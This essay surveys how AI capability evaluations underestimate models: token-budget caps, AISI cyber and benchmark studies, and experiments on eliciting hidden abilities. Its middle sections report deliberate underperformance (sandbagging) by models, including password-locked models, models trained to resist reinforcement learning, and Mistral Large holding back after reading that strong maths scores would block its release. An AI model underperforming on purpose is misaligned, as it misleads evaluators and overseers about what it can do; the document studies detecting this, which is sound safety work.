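*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows three attempts by a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to find the smallest odd prime that divides $2019^8+1$. In one, the model gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic error and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token cap.

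Statisticians call the last attempt right-censored because observation ended before the outcome was known. If a run would naturally take $T$ tokens and the cap is $C$, the tester records $\min(T,C)$. When $T > C$, the tester doesn't learn whether the answer would have been right. The same problem arises with programs that solve logical formulas. *Too much information* (2022) explains that researchers who stop such a program early know only that it was still running when they stopped it.

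A cap can easily turn "not yet solved" into "cannot". Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks once each, with these invented results:

| Tokens used per task | Solved | Finished without solving | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| 1 million | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 million | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 million | 60 | 35 | 5 |

Testers who stop at 1 million tokens will report a score of 30%. Of the other 70 tasks, the model has failed 10 and not finished 60, so its eventual score could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. At 100 million tokens, the range narrows to 60–65%. Readers who see only the 30% score may conclude that the model cannot do any of the other 70 tasks.

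Leaving out the unfinished runs would instead overstate the model's success rate. At 1 million tokens, the model has solved 30 of the 40 tasks it has finished, or 75%. This is more than it will ever achieve on the full set, because the tasks it can solve in this example tend to finish early.

The "solved" column shows how capability changes with computing budget. If capability is still rising when the test ends, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

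### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such curves. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. It adds earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models, only two of which took all seven tests.

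They made three changes together on the five main benchmarks. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. They used compaction, summarising the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. They let a model submit up to 999 answers, but ended the run if it kept repeating itself. Each model made ten runs at each task. In five runs, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other five, they told it only that its answer had been saved.

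The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget other evaluators typically use and the new cap. Where typical budgets vary, the baseline is the highest of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | New cap | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
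| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results vary by about 10 or 11 points on either side of the two large averages, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks had less room to rise because evaluators already run them with millions of tokens.

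These scores are generous in that a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

One of the cybersecurity tests has 71 exercises in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks of this kind only with 10 million tokens or more, which is about six tasks if the figure refers to all 71. All ten models that took this test were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores at the cap are lower bounds on what they could achieve with a larger budget.

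AISI had already published a figure of 8% in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The later study reused earlier data, so the two figures probably come from overlapping runs and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The March study also included separate tests by Irregular, a partner organisation with its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In both sets of tests, newer models kept gaining at high budgets while older ones gained less. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points.

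AISI found a similar pattern in longer exercises on cyber ranges, with budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of levelling off. AISI later reported that no model had completed the company attack, called The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

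There is less evidence at the highest budgets. For several models, AISI averaged 15 runs of The Last Ones up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, two of five models did level off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further, while the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### Percentage points or relative gains

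AISI's July post also gives two larger figures. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and raising it to 5 million improved performance by about 22% on "maths and academic tasks", a category in which AISI names only Humanity's Last Exam. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* repeats the figures without specifying this either.

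The 22% is probably a relative gain. It cannot be an average gain in percentage points across the paper's six models, because they gained only 11.9 points over the much wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. At 5 million tokens the models solved 41.7% of the questions on average, so a relative gain of 22% would mean they had solved about 34% at 1 million, a difference of 7.5 points.

The models solved about two-thirds of the software benchmark tasks at the cap, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points. The published averages don't rule out a gain of 25 points there, but AISI gives both figures in the same sentence, so they probably use the same unit.

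### How the budget changes the apparent speed of progress

Researchers often track progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI uses a probability of 80%. It estimates that the best current models have a horizon on its cyber tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

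For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI also found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with the larger budget. According to The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. AISI's older estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers a longer period, from late 2024, so comparing it with the 40 to 50 days would exaggerate the effect of the budget.

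The budget affects the trend because newer models tend to make better use of a long run. AISI says that until late 2025, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A low cap hid little of what those models could do, but it hides much more of what a model can do if it keeps making progress. Testers who keep an old budget so that their results stay comparable will therefore most underestimate the newest model, which is usually the one awaiting release.

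This pattern has exceptions. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from a tenfold increase in budget once it had begun to solve tasks. Newer models gained clearly more on the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks they analysed. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

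### Where a larger budget does not help

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check whether the advice is good.

Some of the results support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where the models could run code to test their work, this feedback made no significant difference to whether they eventually succeeded.

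But the explanation is incomplete, because half the HealthBench runs included feedback, a score after every answer, and the gain was still only 0.5 points. The score did not show what the answer had missed, so it may have been of little use. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the harness or the automated marking may have been at fault.

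McFadyen and colleagues did find a large gain on HealthBench when they divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and kept the best. The share of tasks on which a model reached a threshold score rose from 50% to 78%. However, some of this gain is probably spurious, because a language model marked the answers noisily, and choosing the best of ten marks favours answers that it overrated. They argue that the errors cancel out because they go equally in both directions, but that is true of an average, not of the highest of ten marks.

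Even where agents can measure their own progress, one long run may be a poor use of a budget. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. They compared the agents' progress with that from starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. All four agents kept improving, and several at first improved faster than fresh starts would have. In the combined results, though, all four were improving more slowly than fresh starts would have by the time they reached the largest budgets. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones with the same total budget.

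McFadyen and colleagues found that the best way to divide a token budget also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the three newest models they tested did worse when the budget was split ten ways. A curve from single long runs can therefore level off even when dividing the same number of tokens differently would reveal more capability.

### More effort or larger tasks

Almost any system might look better if someone spends enough on it, so Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, compares the cost of a run with what a person would charge for the same task. A model may cost more to run because it is attempting larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it is using more computation on a task of the same size. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second case, where the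 cost rises as a fraction of the human cost. He expects a model's cost to grow roughly in line with the human cost up to some length of task, after which each further improvement becomes much more expensive. His graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show how much each effect contributes.

Raising AISI's cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens multiplies the budget by 20 and the horizon by 7. The allowance per hour of human work therefore rises from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens, nearly threefold. On this estimate, most of the larger budget goes to longer tasks, and some to using more tokens for each hour of human work. The estimate is crude because many runs finish before they reach the cap.

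AISI's other evidence is harder to interpret. AISI reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, or a little more slowly. But in its examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. That is about 1,000 times as many tokens for 60 times as much work, so long tasks would use many more tokens per hour of human work than short ones. As of July, AISI had not published the full analysis.

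Long tasks can be cheaper for a model than for a person. The exercise The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, or $2,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 per run, so even if only one run in ten succeeded, a success would cost about $800 on average. When a low budget cap hides a capability like this, users will have good reason to pay for it after release. Performance that costs far more than hiring an expert is less of a concern, unless no expert would agree to help the user.

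### The cost of measuring a ceiling

In the March study, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a cap of 50 million tokens, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. A complete evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. Running 71 tasks five times each at $10 per run would cost about $3,600 per model.

Finding the ceiling could cost far more than that. AISI illustrates the effect of a larger budget with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If each doubling kept adding the same number of percentage points, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The evaluation could then cost up to $90,000, though runs that succeed early would reduce the cost.

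AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that saves testers money by continuing tests where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants to use the model economically. It can still be below the ceiling, because a few difficult tasks may be solvable only at a higher cost per success.

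Predicting the results of long runs from short ones would take less compute, but AISI still lists this as an open question. Jiang and colleagues' statistical model can estimate success at any budget up to the cap, but not beyond it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do forecast beyond their tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They use the probabilities that individual queries will produce a particular behaviour to estimate the risk across far more queries. This helps with many short requests, but an agent on a long task may need to get through steps that no short run reached.

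For now, testers who want to know what a model does with 100 million tokens have to pay for 100 million tokens. Their result will apply only to the harness they used, and a better one could improve results at every budget. But testers can measure this part of the latent gap before release, because larger budgets, unlike tools that nobody has invented, are already available. If they expect tokens to cost a tenth as much in two years, they can spend $100 on a run now to find out what a $10 run will achieve then.

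## Experiments that search for abilities a model does not show

A better harness or a larger budget can raise a score when the model is already working on the task as well as it can. A model may also have an ability it does not use, however long it runs, because its developers trained it to behave differently or because nobody has found the right way to ask. Researchers have several methods for bringing out such abilities, but it is hard to judge how well they work on ordinary models, because when a search finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or the search may have missed it.

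Some researchers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves. They know what the model can do and how to trigger the ability, so they can measure how much of it each search method recovers.

### Models that need a password

The standard version of this experiment is in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The model's score without the password is the starting point, and its score with the password is the target.

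Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to translate like a professional but cannot include a French-English dictionary. A password is reasonable by this standard because it contains no help with the task.

Their main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and four kinds of task: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked best. On tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but MMLU required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative and harder to memorise.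 Each MMLU answer is one of four letters and carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked models did better than that model but usually stayed well below the level that the password unlocked, no matter how many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for testers of very capable models, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert, nobody can write a demonstration as good as the model's best work.

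Training a model on demonstrations from one locked area often restored its performance in other locked areas. For example, training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the rest. This sometimes worked even when each area had its own password. Demonstrations from an area that the researchers had never locked were much less effective.

Testers who have no good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and further training makes its successful behaviour more likely. In one version, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on the two programming tasks, provided that the model's weak behaviour sometimes succeeded.

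When successes are too rare, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success, and in the other rounds the model trains on 64 wrong answers. Results on the mathematics problems were worse when the imitated model was very poor at mathematics. A model's own behaviour can also make successes rare. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform selectively, and these models resisted reinforcement learning on tasks in biosecurity and AI research.

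### Searching without knowing which models are hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they searched had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic exercise by AISI, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless given a password, and the other three were benign. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

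In the first phase, the second team could not train the models. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading test records, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly. It judged each benign model more than 90% likely to be underperforming, and named Cedar as the only model fit to release.

Prompting caused much of the confusion. The team tried worked examples and 16 other instructions, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for suspicious improvements. But many of these prompts raised the benign models' scores at least as much as Cedar's, and different models responded to different prompts.

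The team's expectations also misled it about Yew, a benign model made by adding layers to a copy of a small public model. The extra layers did nothing except make Yew look larger. Because the team expected a model of that size to do better, it concluded with 95% confidence that Yew was holding back. Testers could make the same mistake with any model whose size or reputation leads them to overestimate its abilities.

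In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models, and trained them on one correct solution written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team correctly changed its verdict on Cedar. By the end, the team had classified two of the five models correctly. It missed Oak this time because Oak underperformed only on a test of computer hacking, and the team ran out of time to train on that test.

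Taylor and colleagues later did that training themselves, and Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks did not change the score. Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, gained 17 points on hacking after training on a single science question. Testers who train a model on convenient tasks and hope the effect spreads could therefore miss an ability that the model withholds only in one dangerous field.

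Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Training also improved some benign models, so improvement after training is poor evidence that a model was hiding something. This problem matters less to testers who only want to know how much a model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that planted locks may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own, and that one team and ten models (including five from a practice round) are too few to estimate success rates.

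### How the methods compare

Fine-tuning requires someone to write or find correct answers. Testers can avoid this by adding random noise to the weights of a copy of the model. The noise may disrupt whatever holds the ability back before it damages the ability itself.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried about 100 noise levels with five random draws each. They divided the best score by the score without noise. For models that were not underperforming, this ratio averaged no more than 1.14 on any test. For models instructed to underperform, it averaged between 1.2 and 10.3. They also tested Mistral Large after it read a note saying it would not be released if it did too well at mathematics. It solved two-thirds of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy copies solved them all.

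Luck is unlikely to explain that last result, even though taking the best of about 500 runs favours lucky ones. If each answer had an independent two-thirds chance of being right, the probability of 30 answers all being right would be about 1 in 190,000, so even 500 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of including such a result.

Noise has worked less well since then. In the auditing exercise, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared noise with several other methods, using models instructed to underperform and locked models from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025). *The Elicitation Game* had introduced a second kind of lock, circuit-breaking,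 which was harder to undo than an ordinary password lock.

The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly. "Opening the reply" means the testers wrote the first words of the model's answer. The last row gives results for a new method by Niyigaba and colleagues that adjusts selected parts of the network.

| Method | Llama 70B, told to underperform | Qwen 32B, told to underperform | Mistral, password-locked | Mistral, circuit-broken |
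|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 27.3 | Not given | Not given |
| Opening the reply | 27.8 | 67.8 | 50.3 | 60.8 |
| Five worked examples | 20.0 | 73.0 | 51.4 | 26.8 |
| Noise | 40.7 | 56.5 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 | 57.1 | 21.5 | 55.2 |
| Adjusting selected parts | 76.8 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 |

Each of the established methods did badly on at least one model. Fine-tuning was by far the best on Llama, but on the password-locked Mistral it scored less than half as high as prompting with five worked examples. Greenblatt and colleagues had found the opposite with their locked models, where worked examples did nothing.

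Differences in the experiments probably explain part of this disagreement. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their MMLU model to resist worked examples, and they needed hundreds of demonstrations to unlock it by fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues appear to have used far fewer. In *The Elicitation Game*, the best method also depended on the task. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model for a programming task.

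Part of the disagreement about noise may come from differences in scoring. Tice and colleagues kept the best result for each model, while Niyigaba and colleagues chose their settings on separate questions and averaged five trials. Keeping the best result is reasonable when the aim is to find the most a model can do, as long as testers confirm that result on new questions.

Testers can guard against these differences by trying several methods. If they write the start of the reply, give worked examples and fine-tune, and then take the best of the three results for each model, they get 74.5% for Llama, 73.0% for Qwen, 51.4% for the password-locked Mistral and 60.8% for the circuit-broken one. This beats the new method on two of the four models and is at most 2.3 points behind on the others.

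Not every tester can use every method. An outside evaluator who reaches a model only through the developer's servers may be limited to prompts.

| Method | What testers need | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ordinary use of the model | Many different prompts would release the ability | Testers miss the right wording, and benign models improve too |
| Worked examples | Ordinary use and a few correct answers | The model follows the pattern of the examples | Training has made the model ignore them |
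| Fine-tuning | A copy whose weights they can change and good demonstrations | The demonstrations match the hidden ability | The demonstrations are weak, or come from another field |
| Reinforcement learning | A copy whose weights they can change, a way to grade answers and thousands of attempts | The model already succeeds sometimes | There are no successes to reinforce |
| Noise | A copy whose weights they can change and an automatic score | The suppression is more fragile than the ability | Noise damages the ability as well |

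### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning trains a model on at least one correct answer, so success afterward may show only that the model has learned something new. A newly learned ability does not count as latent, because a latent capability has to be in the original weights.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training does not determine whether a capability is elicited or created. Training on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes existing behaviour more frequent, especially if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

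Password experiments provide the clearest evidence that training revealed an ability rather than created it, because the model could already use the ability when given the password. The amount of training data is also informative. One solution to a programming problem cannot contain the methods for solving hundreds of others, so if training on that solution restores most of a model's performance on the others, the model must already have had those methods.

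In one test in the auditing exercise, training clearly taught the models the solution. They played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single game, most models almost never lost, because they only had to repeat the moves from that game.

Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points could reflect new learning or an ability that the original model had before it was locked but did not normally show. The gap is probably also somewhat inflated, because Taylor and colleagues saved several versions during training and kept the one that did best on the test.

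A tester without a password can use two controls. One is to give the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them the ability. The other is to test the trained model on tasks largely unrelated to the demonstration. In the auditing exercise, one small benign model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles after training on a single programming solution, the same gain as after training on a puzzle. A programming solution teaches little about such puzzles, so the training more likely brought out something general that the model could already do, such as giving its answer in the expected form.

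These controls still depend on judging which models are similar and which tasks are unrelated. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes operational definitions of teaching and eliciting that researchers could use to measure the difference between the two.

The objection is much weaker when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can do the same fine-tuning, so the developer has to worry about the resulting ability whether the training taught it or revealed it. The objection is stronger when the developer keeps the weights private and asks what new tools alone could add.

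### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for unused abilities in the numbers that a network computes while it processes a prompt. In an early example, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image models on simple artificial pictures. At certain points in training, a model could already change a feature such as colour correctly if the researchers altered its internal numbers, but not yet in response to ordinary prompts. Because the pictures were very simple, this result is only suggestive for large language models.

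Niyigaba and colleagues did something similar with attention heads, the parts of a transformer language model that carry information between positions in the text. They asked each model the same 400 questions twice, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they measured how closely the outputs of every pair of heads varied together across questions. They kept the strongest quarter of these links and sorted the heads into closely linked groups.

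When the models underperformed, the heads had fewer links within their own groups. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In all four models, this raised the underperforming score by more than switching off random heads did on average. When the models were trying to answer correctly, switching off the same heads lowered the score by at most 1.25 percentage points. For the last row of the table above, they trained a small adjustment to these heads using correct demonstrations, so the teaching objection applies to that row too.

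Reading a model's internal state is less reliable when the tester does not know what to look for. In the auditing exercise, the searchers used a probe, a simple classifier they had trained to tell honest from dishonest statements using the model's internal numbers. It correctly gave high readings on Cedar, but it also reacted to double negatives in two other models, one of them benign, and the searchers did not trust it enough to act on it.

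*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of missing tools. It examines whether a model's internal state reflects what kind of outside help a request needs. It sorts requests into eight classes using three yes-or-no distinctions: whether the request needs information from elsewhere, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. Booking the cheapest flight involves all three.

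Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The probes identified the class correctly 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, before the model had written anything. When the researchers gave the same models four examples and asked them to name the class themselves, the models were right only 54% to 69% of the time.

That gap overstates how much information the models contain but do not show in their answers, because the probes had 1,600 labelled examples and the models had four. Much of the information was also in the wording of the requests. Simple classifiers that saw only the text got 83–86% right. On requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers' to 36–39%. The models' internal states therefore seem to contain some information beyond obvious cues in the wording.

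Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether models use this information when selecting or running a tool. A model could represent that a request needs a live database and still be unable to use one. The researchers also trained their probes on examples of all eight classes, so the experiment is not evidence that a probe could identify a kind of help that nobody had labelled in advance.

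In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three commercial models and found none in which a supernatural event or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When he asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models supplied them in 80% to 87% of trials. The evidence is weaker here because he labelled all the outputs himself and his direct requests were for lists of examples rather than stories. The result mainly concerns what models tend to write, but it is a reminder that 300 outputs without a behaviour are little guide to what a different request would produce.

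### Why a missing tool is different from a lock

A password-locked model could use its hidden ability on the day of the test. Testers fail to elicit it only because they do not know the password, which is a short piece of text. No infrastructure is missing. Greenblatt and colleagues write that experiments with locked models show only whether a method finds abilities that a prompt could reach, and that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what a model would gain from tools or a better harness.

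The fifty-step task shows how large the difference can be. Only the checker is missing, and nothing in the model suppresses the ability. Rewording the prompt cannot supply a checker, and adding noise to the weights would probably make each step less reliable.

Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could substitute for the checker only by greatly lowering the model's error rate, which would be teaching the model. Without that reduction, testers could try all five methods, correctly conclude that the model was not hiding anything, and still miss a latent gap of 80 percentage points.

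Searching inside the model has the same difficulty. Niyigaba and colleagues found which attention heads to switch off by comparing a model when it was underperforming with the same model at full performance. If a tool is missing, the poor score is already the best the model can get without it, so testers would have no better performance to compare it with until they built or simulated the tool.

The search methods are still useful alongside simulation, because a model may lack a tool and also refuse the task. Testers who simulate a checker could run it with the original model and a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing.

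Success against planted locks is also limited evidence about suppressed abilities in general. Researchers trained these locks in a simple way, and a developer who wanted to hide an ability could in theory hide it from any feasible test. Abilities that go unused for natural reasons may also be harder to find, because the locked models were trained on the behaviour that the lock hid, which may have made it easier to recover than an ability the model has rarely used.

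### An experiment with hidden tools

Researchers could test the case of missing infrastructure directly by hiding a tool instead of a password. Organisers would take a fixed model and build a set of tools, each for a different task. The tools would have to be new and unpublished, so that neither the model's training data nor the searchers' experience included them. Removing a familiar tool from an old model would work less well, since any expert would guess what was missing.

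The organisers would run the unchanged model on each task with and without its tool. They would then choose 20 tasks where the tool raises the success rate from below 10% to above 50%, and 20 where it makes almost no difference. They would also try each tool with a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeded, they would drop the task, because the success would probably be due mostly to the tool.

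Two teams of searchers would then receive the model, the tasks and an ordinary harness, but not the tools. Only one team would get a one-sentence description of what each tool does, so that it could simulate the tool by hand. Both teams could use any method, including fine-tuning copies of the model and studying the records of failed runs. For each task, they would have to state whether its tool would raise the model's success rate above 50%.

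A team that guessed at random would be right about 20 times out of 40, and would have a 4% chance of being right 26 times or more. The organisers should also compare the teams with a simple rule, such as predicting a gain whenever many of the failed runs came close to a solution. If the rule did as well as the teams, the more resource-intensive methods would have added nothing.

The informed team would represent testers who can simulate infrastructure that does not exist yet, and the uninformed team would represent testers who have not foreseen it. The second comparison is imperfect because the organisers would have thought of every tool themselves, and some real inventions may be much stranger. The experiment also could not show how common latent capabilities are, because the organisers would decide that half the tools work. But if the informed team did well and the uninformed team did no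 better than chance, developers would have good reason to put more effort into forecasting and simulating tools than into searching the model for abilities that need them.

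## Surveys of past gains, and whether they predict future ones

Testers who cannot build or simulate a future tool can look at how much past tools added and assume the next ones will add about as much. A developer could then keep a safety margin. If past tools typically added ten points, for example, the developer would restrict any model that scored within ten points of a dangerous level. This works only if researchers have measured past gains well and future gains resemble them.

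### A common unit for gains

Ten percentage points on a mathematics test and ten on a test of general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Let $f(C)$ be the score of a plain model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$. If an enhancement lifts a model trained with $C$ to the score $p^*$, its compute-equivalent gain is

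$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } f(C') = p^*.$$

Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores 40% on a test, and a tool raises its score to 55%. If a model without the tool would need $8C$ of training compute to score 55%, the tool's gain is 8.

Researchers rarely know the whole curve $f$, so Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small enhanced models that had beaten larger plain ones. In one case, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model trained as a verifier picked the most promising one. Together they beat the version with 175 billion weights, which took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

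Where they found no such pair, they sometimes assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. On another mathematics test, 200 times as much compute had raised the score by 20 points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. Under this assumption, the better training was equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

### The first broad survey

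Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Do the weights stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on factual and mathematical questions, none in translation | No |
| Prompting | Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | Yes |
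| Scaffolding | An agent that explores many possible programs | More than 10 on a programming test | Yes |
| Choice of solution | A verifier that picks from 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics problems | Yes, but the verifier needs training |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two tests, more than 67 on two harder ones | No |

Most of the surveyed enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Running an enhanced model could cost much more than running the original, up to 200 times as much with a verifier.

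The survey compiled published results and included no new experiments. Most of its figures come from the papers that introduced each technique, and Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers may choose tests that favor their own methods. Their estimates for step-by-step reasoning show how much the choice of models and tests can matter. In the main survey, the gain was more than 9 on many tests, measured on Google's PaLM family of models. The largest PaLM model had received too little training for its size, so the extra compute had improved its performance less than it should have. When they repeated the calculation with other models and eight other tests, seven of the estimates fell between 1.2 and 2. The eighth was meaningless because the larger plain model had done worse than the smaller one.

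A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean either that the enhancement helps a lot or that extra training helps very little. If no plain model could do the task at any size, $C'$ does not exist and the gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for many agents for this reason. For example, a plain language model cannot operate laboratory equipment, however much compute is used to train it. These cases matter most to anyone looking for latent capabilities, because the infrastructure lets the model do a task it could not do at all without it.

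### METR's experiments with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published results from testing agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions. With basic agent software, the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded 30% of the time. This gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

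METR then kept the June version fixed and improved the software. It added tools, rewrote the prompts and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

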